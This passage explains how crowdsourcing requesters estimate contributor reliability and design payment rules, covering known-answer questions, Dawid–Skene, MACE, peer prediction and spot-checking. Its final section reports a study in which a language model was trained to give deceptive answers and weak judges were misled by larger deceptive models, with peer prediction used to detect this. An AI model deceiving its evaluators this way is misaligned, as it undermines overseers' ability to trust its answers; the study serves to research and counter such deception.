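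When feedback teaches people, their average over all known-answer questions understates their current accuracy. Suppose someone gets 6 of their first 10 questions right, learns from the mistakes, and gets 9 of the next 10. Their average is 75 percent, although they are probably now right about 90 percent of the time. A requester can treat the first few questions as practice and base pay only on later ones that the contributor has not seen before.

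## Estimating reliability from agreement between contributors

If several people answer each target question, the requester can estimate their reliability from how often they agree, without any known answers. Two people who are usually right will usually agree, while someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions will agree with anyone only about half the time.

### Three contributors

Suppose Emma and Farid are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and Grace on 60 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so Emma being wrong about a question makes Farid no more likely to be wrong about it. Emma and Farid are both right on 64 percent of questions and both wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. Each of them agrees with Grace on 56 percent.

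The requester sees only these three rates, but can work back to the accuracies with a formula from Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*. If a contributor's accuracy is p, call 2p − 1 their edge, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two people's edges. Here the products are 0.36 for Emma and Farid, and 0.12 for each of them with Grace. To find Emma's edge, the requester multiplies the two products that include her and divides by the one that does not:

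edge² = (0.36 × 0.12) / 0.12 = 0.36

Emma's edge is 0.6, so her accuracy is 80 percent. For Grace, the same calculation gives a squared edge of 0.12 × 0.12 / 0.36 = 0.04, so her edge is 0.2 and her accuracy is 60 percent.

Agreement between two contributors would not be enough to estimate how reliable each one is. An agreement rate of 68 percent could come from two people who are each right 80 percent of the time, or from one who is always right and one who is right 68 percent of the time.

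Even with three contributors, the formula gives only the square of the edge, so the edge itself could be negative. Accuracies of 20, 20 and 40 percent would produce the same agreement rates as 80, 80 and 60 percent. Bonald and Combes rule out the lower set by assuming that the average contributor does better than chance.

Once the requester has each contributor's accuracy, p, the best way to combine yes-or-no answers is to weight each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), if both answers are equally common and errors are independent. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and someone who is right 95 percent of the time gets 2.94. One contributor with 95 percent accuracy therefore outvotes two with 80 percent accuracy, which cannot happen under Figure Eight's default weights.

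Agreement gives a less precise estimate of accuracy than the same number of known-answer questions. To estimate Emma's accuracy as precisely as 50 known-answer questions would, the requester needs all three people to answer about 670 target questions. If Grace were also right 80 percent of the time, about 120 would be enough. Bonald and Combes proved that every method needs many more questions when the best contributors are weak. However, the requester wanted the target questions answered anyway.

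The formula fails badly if the errors are not independent. Suppose Farid copies all of Emma's answers. They now agree 100 percent of the time, and each still agrees with Grace 56 percent of the time. Emma's squared edge becomes 1 × 0.12 / 0.12 = 1, so she and Farid both get an estimated accuracy of 100 percent, while Grace's drops to 56 percent. The answers would look the same if those estimates were correct, so collecting more answers would not distinguish the two cases. But a test of ten known-answer questions would have an 89 percent chance of revealing at least one mistake by Emma.

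### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

When there are more than two labels, or when contributors make different mistakes on different classes, the requester has to estimate a confusion matrix for each contributor. Dawid and Skene developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to estimate error rates in patient records when the patient's true response was not available.

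Their algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the contributors. For the job of labelling websites G (general audience) or X (pornographic), it works like this:

1. Make a first guess at each answer, usually from the votes. If three of four contributors mark a site X, it starts with a 75 percent probability of being X.
2. Use these probabilities as a provisional answer key to fill in each contributor's confusion matrix. The contributor who marked the site G gets 0.75 of a mistake on an X site and 0.25 of a correct answer on a G site. Also estimate how common each class is by averaging the probabilities over all the sites.
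3. Work out each site's probabilities again. For each class, take its estimated frequency and multiply it by the probability that each contributor would give the label they gave if that were the true class. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers hardly change.

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how this kind of alternation can overturn a majority, using a simpler method with a single weight for each worker. Three workers judge whether six pairs of product listings describe the same product, though one worker skips the first pair. Majority vote gets the sixth pair wrong and ties on the first. If the tie is broken correctly, the workers have made three, two and one mistakes compared with these provisional answers, and the method gives them weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. On the next pass,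 the third worker outweighs the other two on the sixth pair, and all six answers are right.

The result depended on a lucky tie-break, though. If the tie had gone the other way, each worker would have had two mistakes and the same weight, so the method would have changed nothing.

The Dawid–Skene algorithm can also settle on a poor solution if its starting values are poor. *Globally Optimal Crowdsourcing Quality Management* (2015) describes a test in which 19 workers each compared 48 pairs of images and judged whether both showed the same sportsperson. Depending on the starting point, the algorithm in that study estimated either that workers were almost always right or that they were almost always wrong, in which case it reversed their answers. Both solutions fit the responses about equally well. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the sensible solution, but this relies on the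 assumption that most workers do better than chance.

Jin and colleagues point out that sparse data causes another problem. A job with 120 dog breeds needs a matrix of 14,400 cells for each contributor, and someone who has labelled 50 photographs leaves almost all the cells empty. The requester can instead use a single accuracy for each person or pool the data of people who make similar mistakes.

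### MACE

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) proposed a model with far fewer numbers to estimate, called Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE). It assumes that on each question a contributor either gives the correct label or "spams", which means picking a label without regard to the question. The model estimates each contributor's competence, which is their probability of not spamming, and how often they pick each label when they do spam. For 120 dog breeds, that is 120 numbers per contributor.

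MACE unrealistically assumes that people are always right when they try, but its competence scores were still good estimates of workers' accuracy. On three language tasks from Mechanical Turk, scores from the better of two versions of MACE correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a worker's average agreement with others. The labels themselves improved much less. MACE got 93 percent right on one task, compared with 90 percent for majority vote, and 94 percent compared with 93 on another. On the third, both got 99 percent.

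Estimating reliability from agreement can work even when careful contributors are not in the majority. Hovy and colleagues simulated groups of 20 contributors in which at most ten were careful. MACE needed fewer careful contributors than majority vote did to recover the right labels, because random guessers do not consistently agree with anyone. Contributors who always chose the first label made the right labels harder to recover than random guessers did, because they all agreed with one another.

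Hovy and colleagues also warn against removing the contributors who agree least with the rest. Removing them always raises agreement among those who remain, whether or not the removed contributors were wrong. Rising agreement also doesn't show when to stop, because it continues until only one contributor is left.

### Screening by agreement in 2026

Researchers still use agreement to decide whose work to keep. For *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) had eight Mechanical Turk workers label each Reddit post as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. In the best trial settings, 80 percent of the labels matched the majority for their post. In the first two full batches, the figure was 75 and 71 percent. The team found that a few very active workers were labelling posts without reading them, although every worker had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of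 at least 98 percent.

The researchers then calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other workers on the same post. They flagged anyone below 25 percent and had other people redo the work, which raised agreement in the two batches to 87 and 91 percent. For later batches, they admitted only workers with at least 20 earlier labels and at least 50 percent agreement.

Leaving out a worker's own vote was sensible, because including it would inflate their agreement with the majority. But the limits were loose. Someone who picks one of three labels at random will match the majority a third of the time on average, which is above the 25 percent limit. In the final dataset, 78 percent of the posts were labelled "neither", so a worker who always chose "neither" could easily pass both limits. That worker would have failed a gold set with equal numbers of each label.

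Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There*, applied MACE to labels from both crowd workers and language models. The labels described how long a tweet's author would stay in the city tagged in the tweet: less than a day, up to 30 days, or longer. Five workers labelled each tweet. In each batch, the researchers removed the worker with the lowest competence score and recalculated the agreement among the rest, repeating this until agreement reached a set level. Separately, they asked six language models the same question, dropped the two that agreed least with the others, and used MACE to combine the labels from the remaining four.

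The members of each panel now agreed reasonably well with one another, but the two panels gave the same label to only 36 percent of the tweets. Given how often each panel used each of the three labels, they would have matched on about 46 percent by chance. At least one panel must therefore have mislabelled many of the tweets, and its competence scores did not reflect this.

The researchers settled the conflicts by studying the reasons for them and discarding tweets that remained unclear. With known-answer questions, they might have learned earlier which panel to trust. They had removed tweets that stated the length of the stay, such as "5 days", because these made the task too easy, but some could have served as known-answer questions with those words hidden.

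### Errors that most contributors share

A joint estimate uses the consensus as its answer key, so a person's estimated reliability falls when they are right and most of the others are wrong. Suppose five people label 100 websites, ten of which give medical information about breast cancer. Four of the five label all ten as pornographic. The fifth, a nurse, labels them correctly. On the other 90 sites, each person is right 90 percent of the time and the consensus is almost always right.

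| | True accuracy | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other four | 81% | About 91% |
| The nurse | 91% | About 81% |

The best contributor appears to be the worst, and adding more websites of the same kinds would only make the requester more certain of the wrong ranking. Copying and habitually giving the most common answer have a similar effect. Paying contributors for agreement could make these problems worse by giving them a reason to think alike.

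A requester who has some known answers can check whether contributors' errors are independent. If Emma and Farid each score 80 percent on the known-answer questions and their errors are independent, they should agree on about 68 percent of the target questions. If they agree on 95 percent, they are probably copying or making the same mistakes. The requester can also count the known-answer questions they both got wrong. Out of 50, this would be about two if their errors were independent and about ten if one had copied the other.

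### Adding known answers to a joint estimate

Known answers can also go directly into the Dawid–Skene algorithm. For each known-answer question, the requester gives the right label a probability of 100 percent at the start and does not let step 3 change it, which is called clamping. When the algorithm fills in contributors' matrices, it counts their answers to these questions as fully right or wrong, alongside the partial counts from the target questions. MACE can use known answers in the same way.

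A few clamped answers are enough to rule out the mirror image. If Emma gets eight out of ten known-answer questions right, her answers are 4,096 times as probable with an accuracy of 80 percent as with 20 percent. The accuracies of everyone who shares questions with her are tied to hers, so this rules out the mirror image for the whole solution. If the model allows for a bias that everyone shares, such as the students' low price guesses, clamped answers also correct it.

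Clamping helps much less with an error that the model cannot represent. Suppose the requester of the website labels adds 50 known-answer questions with the same share of medical sites, and each person also labels 1,000 target sites. The four who misjudge medical sites score about 81 percent on the known answers, but they still match the consensus on about 91 percent of the targets. The algorithm weights every question equally, so it still estimates their accuracy at more than 90 percent. This dilution may be one reason the joint estimate with the wrong model needed so many known answers in the simulations by Liu and colleagues.

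A two-stage estimate avoids the dilution because it uses only the 50 known answers to judge people. It would rank the nurse first, but the medical sites would still get the wrong label because, with the weights given earlier, the nurse's vote counts for 2.3 and the other four votes total 5.8. To correct those labels, the requester has to notice that the mistakes on the known-answer questions are all about medical sites. The requester can then change the instructions or send such sites to the nurse.

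### Comparisons on the same data

Zheng and colleagues compared 17 ways of combining workers' answers on five crowdsourced datasets, first without known answers and then with them. In one test, they used each worker's results on 20 known-answer questions as the starting point for the algorithm. The table shows the percentage of final labels that were correct on the four tasks with fixed answer options.

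| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Dawid–Skene, started from a 20-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same product? | 89.7 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 93.3 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 54.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| What age rating should a website have? | 36.0 | 36.1 | 36.9 |

Estimating reliability from agreement improved three of the four results by 3 to 7 points. The gain on the product task was larger than it looks, because 88 percent of the pairs were different products, so answering "different" every time would be right 88 percent of the time. The F1 score, which focuses on finding the matching pairs, was 72 out of 100 for Dawid–Skene and 59 for majority vote.

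Starting the algorithm from test results added little accuracy. Only workers in the tweet task had taken a real test, and the researchers simulated the others from workers' existing answers. The algorithm could also move away from its starting point, so the experiment provides little evidence about how effective known answers are when they alone determine the weights. Starting from test results did help one algorithm that had performed poorly. It gives each worker a single accuracy score, and it rose from 48 to 55 percent correct on the document task.

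In another test, the researchers gave the algorithm the correct answers to up to half of the questions and measured its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy generally improved as they supplied more known answers, but hardly at all on the tweets. Twenty people had labelled each tweet, compared with three for each pair of products, and those 20 labels were already enough for the algorithm to identify the reliable contributors.

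On the website ratings, every method got 35 to 37 percent right, and collecting more than five answers per site did not improve the results. This would be expected if workers shared a standard that differed from the answer key, though the experiment did not look for the cause. On a fifth task, scoring the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, the plain average of all answers beat every method that weighted workers.

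Hovy and colleagues also gave MACE known answers, adding them for 5 percent of the questions at a time. Its labels became more accurate, and its lead over majority vote was greatest when it had only a few known answers. Part of the improvement was automatic, because the accuracy figures included the questions whose answers the researchers had supplied.

A requester choosing between known-answer questions and agreement can consider how many answers each person gives and how likely people are to make the same mistakes. If three people are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their agreement on 1,000 shared target questions measures each person's accuracy about as precisely as 430 known-answer questions would. Few requesters could afford that many known-answer questions. But agreement provides little information about a newcomer who has answered only ten questions,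 and none about anyone in a job that collects one answer per question.

More data does not reduce the error that shared mistakes cause in estimates based on agreement. In the website example, agreement overstates the accuracy of four of the five people by ten points, however many sites they label. An estimate from 16 randomly chosen known-answer questions is also typically off by about ten points, and one from 50 is typically off by less than six.

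## Paying for agreement compared with checking against the truth

Estimates based on agreement treat contributors' answers as fixed, but contributors may change their answers to earn more if the requester pays them for agreeing. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare each contributor's answers with those of other contributors. The rules are designed so that each contributor earns the most by answering honestly if the others do too, and the requester doesn't have to buy any known answers.

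### Paying for matching answers

The simplest rule is output agreement, in which two people answer the same question and each earns a reward if their answers match. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, cite the ESP Game as an example that worked very well in practice. Two strangers saw the same picture and typed words until they had one in common. They could not talk, so the easiest way to match was to describe the picture.

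Matching is much easier when there are only two possible answers. In the earlier job of labelling websites G (general audience) or X (pornographic), 85 percent of the sites are G and an honest worker is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds. When such a worker thinks a site is X, there is only a 41 percent chance that it is. An honest partner will label that site G 55 percent of the time, so the worker is more likely to earn the reward by answering G.

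If everyone works this out and marks every site G, their answers always match. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone answers without looking at the question. No one gains by changing alone, because a worker who starts looking at the sites spends effort and matches less often.

Every rule that pays contributors only according to how their answers compare with each other's has uninformative equilibria, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. If everyone else answers without regard to the questions, a contributor can't earn more by taking the questions into account. Researchers have therefore tried to design rules under which answering honestly at least pays more than answering blindly.

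### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed such a rule for yes-or-no questions. A contributor gets one point for matching a partner on a question. The requester then subtracts the probability that the two would have matched if each had picked answers at random with their usual frequencies. It estimates those frequencies from other questions, using different ones for each person. If one person answers X with frequency x and the other with frequency y, the reward is

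(1 if they match, otherwise 0) − [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)]

In the website job, an honest worker labels 29 percent of the sites X, including some that are really G. Two honest workers give the same label to 68 percent of the sites, compared with the 59 percent expected by chance.

| What the two workers do | Matches | Expected by chance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both look and answer honestly | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
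| Both always answer G | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both answer X at random 15% of the time | 74.5% | 74.5% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always answers G | 71% | 71% | 0 |

People who answer without looking now earn nothing on average, whatever their partners do. A worker with accuracy p has an edge of 2p − 1, and the average reward for two honest workers is twice the product of the two classes' shares and the two workers' edges. With shares of 0.15 and 0.85 and edges of 0.6, that is about 0.092 points. The reward rises with a worker's own accuracy, so looking is worthwhile if each point is worth enough money. If a worker values the effort of looking at a site at 3 cents, a point has to be worth about 33 cents.

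The rule works less well when one class is very rare. If only 1 percent of the sites were X, a point would have to be worth about $4.20 to make the same effort worthwhile. Average pay would still be about 3 cents per site, but a single match or mismatch would change a worker's pay by $4.20.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The proof assumes that errors are independent, that people who try are right more than half the time, and that partners cannot collude. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) also shows that the uninformative equilibria still exist but pay zero. If everyone swapped the two labels, they would earn exactly as much as for honest work, because the rule cannot detect a swap that everyone makes.

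In this model, if there is any chance, however small, that a trustworthy person answers each question, careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The requester does not need to know who the trustworthy people are.

### What people did in experiments

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment with a peer prediction rule. Mechanical Turk workers played a game over many rounds. In each round, every worker privately received one of two signals and chose which of the two to report. The researchers explained how the payments worked and showed the workers what they could earn, but did not explain the theory behind the rule.

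Players soon coordinated on uninformative equilibria. The researchers used a hidden Markov model to infer the players' strategies, which are unobserved, from their sequences of actions. Honesty did not become the usual choice even in versions of the game where some of the uninformative equilibria were unattractive or did not exist. Most players were consistently truthful when their pay did not depend on other people's reports, so in this game, payments that did depend on them made the reports worse.

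The experiment makes fixed pay look better than it would in a real labelling job. Players only had to report a signal they had already seen, so honesty took no extra effort, whereas labellers on fixed pay can save effort by not looking at the items. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point this out and add that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium. A real requester would have good reason to tell workers this. The repeated rounds also gave players time to learn how to coordinate.

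Other experiments found honest reporting. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) cites three. In one, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices and told some of the psychologists that truthful answers, as judged by a peer-based scoring rule, would increase a donation to charity. This group admitted to more of the practices. Unlike the players in the game, they had been told that honest answers would earn more money, and they had no repeated rounds in which to find a better-paying strategy.

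The message about honesty may therefore have mattered more than the formula. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 such rules in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and found limited and generally weak evidence that they affect honesty. Most of the rules are too complex to explain easily to participants, so it is hard to test whether people respond to the incentives.

### A cue that everyone can see

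Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, people gain nothing by agreeing without looking at the task, but they can also agree by looking at something easy and irrelevant. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's main example is peer grading, in which students mark each other's work.

Suppose students grade essays as good or poor. Half the essays are good, and half are longer than 1,000 words, but length is unrelated to quality. A student who reads carefully is right 80 percent of the time. Two careful readers agree on 68 percent of the essays, against 50 percent by chance, so their average reward is 0.18. If students instead call every long essay good and every short one poor, they do almost no work and always agree. Chance agreement is still 50 percent, so their average reward is 0.50.

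Grading by length is also an equilibrium, because when everyone else does it, a student who reads carefully matches them only half the time and earns nothing on average. This does not contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem, because their model assumes that people who make no effort can only guess at random.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that this weakness is unavoidable for rules that use only contributors' reports and do not require the requester to know in advance how answers are distributed. For any such rule, there is a situation in which everyone would be better off using a low-effort cue than answering honestly. In the proof, the cue takes no effort, and people agree on it exactly as often, and in the same pattern, as they agree after careful work. The reports, and therefore the payments, are the same either way, but using the cue saves effort.

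By the theorem, no such rule can guarantee that honest answers earn the most in every job, but some jobs may lack a suitable cue. People have to read the cue in the same way and expect others to use it. A large class might not settle on length alone, but the researchers point out that students who combine several superficial features, such as length, spelling and vocabulary, may arrive at similar grades. They could do this without colluding, by writing down their first impressions.

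### How often the requester has to check

Contributors who are paid for matching a trusted answer have no reason to follow the crowd. In the simplest scheme studied by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, an expert checks each answer with probability p. If the expert checks an answer, the contributor's reward depends on how well that answer matches the expert's. Otherwise, the contributor gets a fixed amount, which can be zero.

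The fixed amount is the same with or without effort, so it does not affect the choice. With effort, a contributor gains p times the average checked reward for careful work but pays the cost of effort. Without effort, the gain is p times the average checked reward for careless work. The two are equal when

p = cost of effort / (average checked reward with effort − average checked reward without effort)

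Suppose answering a question carefully takes effort that a worker values at 3 cents, and the requester pays 20 cents for each checked answer that matches the expert's. Careful workers match 90 percent of the time and earn an average of 18 cents per checked answer, while guessers match half the time and earn 10 cents. The requester therefore has to check slightly more than 3/(18 − 10), or 37.5 percent, of the answers to make careful work worth more than guessing. At exactly 37.5 percent, both are worth 3.75 cents per question after subtracting effort.

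| Reward for a checked match | Matches with effort | Matches without effort | Share to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 90% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 20 cents | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 20 cents | 90% | 80% | Impossible |
| 60 cents | 90% | 50% | 12.5% |

In the second and third rows, a quick look gives a fairly good answer, so careful work earns little extra. In the third row, even checking every answer would not make careful work worth the effort. The requester has to raise the reward or accept the quick answers.

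Tripling the reward cuts the checking to a third. A careful contributor still earns an average of 6.75 cents per answer from checks, as the first and last rows show. But the payments become larger and less frequent, so people who dislike risk will want higher average pay, as they do with a bonus for passing a test.

Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed checking as very wasteful and said that requesters can verify too few answers to motivate effort, but they left out the formal argument. The formula suggests that whether a few checks can motivate effort depends on how large a reward the requester can offer. If people match 90 percent of the time with effort and 50 percent without, checking one answer in ten requires a reward of 75 cents for each match.

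The main advantage of this scheme is that careful honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever other people do. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown used such a system for peer grading in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well.

A requester can use known-answer questions for these checks as long as contributors cannot recognise them. The share of known-answer questions then replaces p.

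### Adding peer prediction to the checks

Paying for agreement when there is no check makes every answer affect pay, but it can reward contributors more for following a shared cue than for working carefully. Continuing the example, suppose the requester pays 20 cents for matching the expert when there is a check and 20 cents for matching another contributor when there is not. Two careful people match each other 82 percent of the time, so each earns 16.4 cents on average for an unchecked answer. If everyone follows a shared cue that is unrelated to the truth, each earns 10 cents on average when checked and 20 cents when not.

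At the 37.5 percent checking rate that was enough on its own, workers earn 16.25 cents on average if everyone follows the cue, and 14 cents after the cost of effort if everyone is careful. The requester has to check 57 percent of the answers before careful work by everyone earns as much as following the cue, and 72 percent to persuade a single person to become careful while everyone else still follows the cue. Subtracting chance agreement from the peer payments does not help, because chance agreement is 50 percent whether everyone follows the cue or everyone is careful.

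Paying workers for agreement makes the problem harder, because the incentive from known-answer checks must then make up for the money workers lose by disagreeing with the group, as well as the effort of careful work.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved a general version of this result. Suppose that, if there were no checks and honest work took no effort, following the cue would be an equilibrium and would pay everyone more than honesty. Then combining checks with peer prediction requires at least as much checking to make honesty the best-paying equilibrium as checks alone require to make it a dominant strategy. They showed that this condition holds for peer prediction rules from 12 earlier papers, including the one by Dasgupta and Ghosh, assuming that everyone sees the same cue without effort and that the cue is equally likely to indicate each possible answer. For some of the rules, they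 also needed to assume a symmetric rule for scoring predictions.

The theorem assumes that rewards cost the requester nothing and that the requester wants only to minimise checking. This makes sense for course marks, points or badges. A requester who pays money would want to minimise the combined cost of checks and rewards, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also assumes that people care only about their average reward and that the chance of a check does not depend on the answer.

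The comparison also sets a demanding standard, because it requires honesty to be the most profitable equilibrium. A requester might need fewer checks, or none, if they expect people to be honest unless they have a strong reason not to be. The theorem is most relevant when contributors can learn from experience or talk to each other.

Expert checks remain expensive. In the National Archives study, an expert judgment cost $1.10 and a crowd judgment cost 4.5 cents. At those prices, checking 37.5 percent of the questions would add about 41 cents per question. If five people answered each question, that would be about 8 cents per answer, almost twice the cost of the answer itself. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the same incentives from fewer checks.

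### Passing the checks down

One approach is to check a small group and use its members to check everyone else. De Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky arranged students in a tree. Teaching assistants check the students at the top, and each lower layer is rewarded for agreeing with the layer above. If the top layer has enough reason to be careful, the next layer does best by being careful too, and so on down the tree, which makes honesty the only equilibrium.

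Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown note that this works only if students know which layer they are in, so the scheme treats them differently from the start. Each student also has to trust that those above are doing their work, because if a student near the top is careless, the students below have a reason to be careless too.

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2020) describes a scheme by Goel and Faltings that uses known-answer questions. A small group of contributors answers these along with ordinary questions, and the requester uses the group's ordinary answers to reward other contributors. A few known-answer questions can therefore support rewards for many people, but the scheme assumes that each contributor uses the same strategy on every question. If someone in the first group recognises the known-answer questions and takes care only over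 those, other contributors' rewards will depend on careless answers.

### Checking some answers more than others

Zarkoob and colleagues kept the direct checks but made the chance of a check depend on the grade a student reports. In their main example, 80 percent of assignments are good, and students and teaching assistants are each right 90 percent of the time. Suppose careful grading takes 3 cents' worth of effort, an answer that is checked and matches earns 75 cents, and an unchecked answer earns nothing.

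A careful student matches the assistant 82 percent of the time, and someone who always answers "good" matches 74 percent. If the requester checks all grades at the same rate, that rate has to be 3/(0.08 × 75), or 50 percent. It is better to check about 10 percent of "good" grades and 29 percent of "poor" ones. Someone who always answers "good" then has few chances to earn a reward, and someone who always answers "poor" is checked more often but is usually wrong. Both average 5.6 cents per assignment, the same as a careful student after the cost of effort, so slightly higher rates make careful grading the best choice.

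If three students grade each assignment, the assistant has to grade only 18 percent of the assignments. With ten students per assignment, the figure is 23 percent, because each assignment has more reports that could lead to a check.

To keep the workload this low, the requester sometimes has to ignore a grade the assistant has already given. If the assistant grades an assignment to check one student's "poor", the requester should not automatically use that grade to check another student who answered "good". Otherwise always answering "good" would become more profitable, and the requester would need more checks overall.

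Zarkoob and colleagues proved that no other policy with the same reward makes honesty a dominant strategy with less work for assistants. The proof covers only cases with two possible grades, and the requester has to know how common each grade is and how accurate people are. The policy also requires spot checks made after the answers are in, so it doesn't work with known-answer questions, which the requester chooses before seeing any responses.

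### Correcting an imperfect reference

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes how to score people against an unreliable answer with known error rates so that, on average, they get the same score as if they had been checked against the truth. Suppose the requester wants to give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, but has only another contributor's answer, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. With the correction, a match earns 1.33 points and a mismatch loses 0.33.

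A correct answer then matches 80 percent of the time and earns 1 point on average, while a wrong answer matches 20 percent of the time and earns 0 on average. Individual scores vary more than they would with a true answer key, and the variation grows as the reference gets less reliable.

A requester can measure the reference's error rates on known-answer questions. Liu and Chen instead estimate these rates from how often contributors give each answer and how often two or three contributors agree. The requester needs to know only which of the two possible answers is more often true. In tests on seven sets of human judgments, the resulting scores ranked people much as scores based on the true answers did.

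Under this system, answering honestly is each person's best strategy whatever the others do, but only if each person uses the same strategy on all questions and errors are independent. Zarkoob and colleagues consider the first assumption unrealistic, since people can decide separately how hard to try on each question. The second fails when people rely on a shared cue. If everyone grades essays by length, for example, their answers always agree, and the method estimates that nobody makes mistakes.

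### Rewarding good predictions

*PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) applies peer prediction to conferences where the people who submit papers also review each other's. In many systems for such conferences, a review cannot affect whether the reviewer's own paper is accepted. This removes the reason to mark down competitors, but also the reason to work hard on a review. Lyon and colleagues proved that no system that treats everyone alike and uses only the reviews can reward effort without also giving people a reason to be dishonest.

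Under PeerBTS, reviewers therefore also predict how many of the other reviewers will approve each paper. Most conference places still go to the papers with the best reviews, but a few go to lottery winners. A reviewer's chance of winning the lottery depends on how well their predictions and reviews fit other people's.

If 20 percent of reviewers approve a paper, someone who predicts 20 percent gets an average prediction score of 0.84, and someone who predicts 50 percent gets 0.75. In simulations, large differences in skill only slightly changed people's chances in the lottery, and giving more places to the lottery lowered the quality of the accepted papers. Lyon and colleagues recommend keeping the number of lottery places small.

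They also acknowledge that the incentive is fundamentally to agree with the majority. If most reviewers judge papers by their authors' reputation, a reviewer does best by predicting and copying those judgments. Other researchers have instead proposed including papers whose quality is already known, which serve as known-answer questions for reviewers.

Lyon and colleagues also analysed data from a workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers. The reviewers predicted papers' final scores on a five-point scale after only a brief first look at each paper, and were off by 0.69 points on average. These predictions were reasonable, but if a quick look is enough to make them, rewarding good predictions may not do much to encourage careful reviewing.

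### Scoring language models by how well they predict each other

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to compare and train language models. Evaluators often have one model grade another's answers, but a strong model can mislead a weaker judge. Qiu and colleagues instead have the weaker model, which they call the expert, predict answers.

Several models first answer the same question. The expert estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The score of the model whose answer served as the clue is

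log(probability with the clue) − log(probability without it)

In one illustration, a model responded to a question about a rule of legal evidence with a made-up answer about mind readers. The expert gave another model's answer a log probability of −309.0 without seeing the made-up answer and −325.4 after seeing it, so the made-up answer scored −16.4. Repeating this for all pairs of models and adding up the results gives each model a total score. The idea is that someone who understands a question can often predict other people's answers, including their mistakes, while a false answer does little to help predict them.

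Qiu and colleagues proved that if all the models have the same beliefs about how answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. They call this assumption unrealistic, and also proved an approximate version of the result for large pools of models whose beliefs vary but come from the same population. Neither result covers models that collude. Models with the same misconception may also predict each other's answers very well, so the problem of shared cues remains.

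The experiments used models released in 2024, which are much weaker than current ones. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. The expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. The original model answered 50.8 percent of the test questions correctly.

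| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after training on peer prediction scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The second round of training recovered between half and three-fifths of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. However, only one of the four models that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive, so most of them were honest.

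Small experts were often better than large ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that cannot solve a question itself relies more on the clue, so a false clue harms its prediction more. Peer prediction worked even when the models were over 100 times the expert's size, whereas judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The pattern also held in tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models.

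But recognising deception is different from recognising correct answers. The researchers also measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were right:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

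With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues say that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are usually low, but this does not explain why some are negative. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

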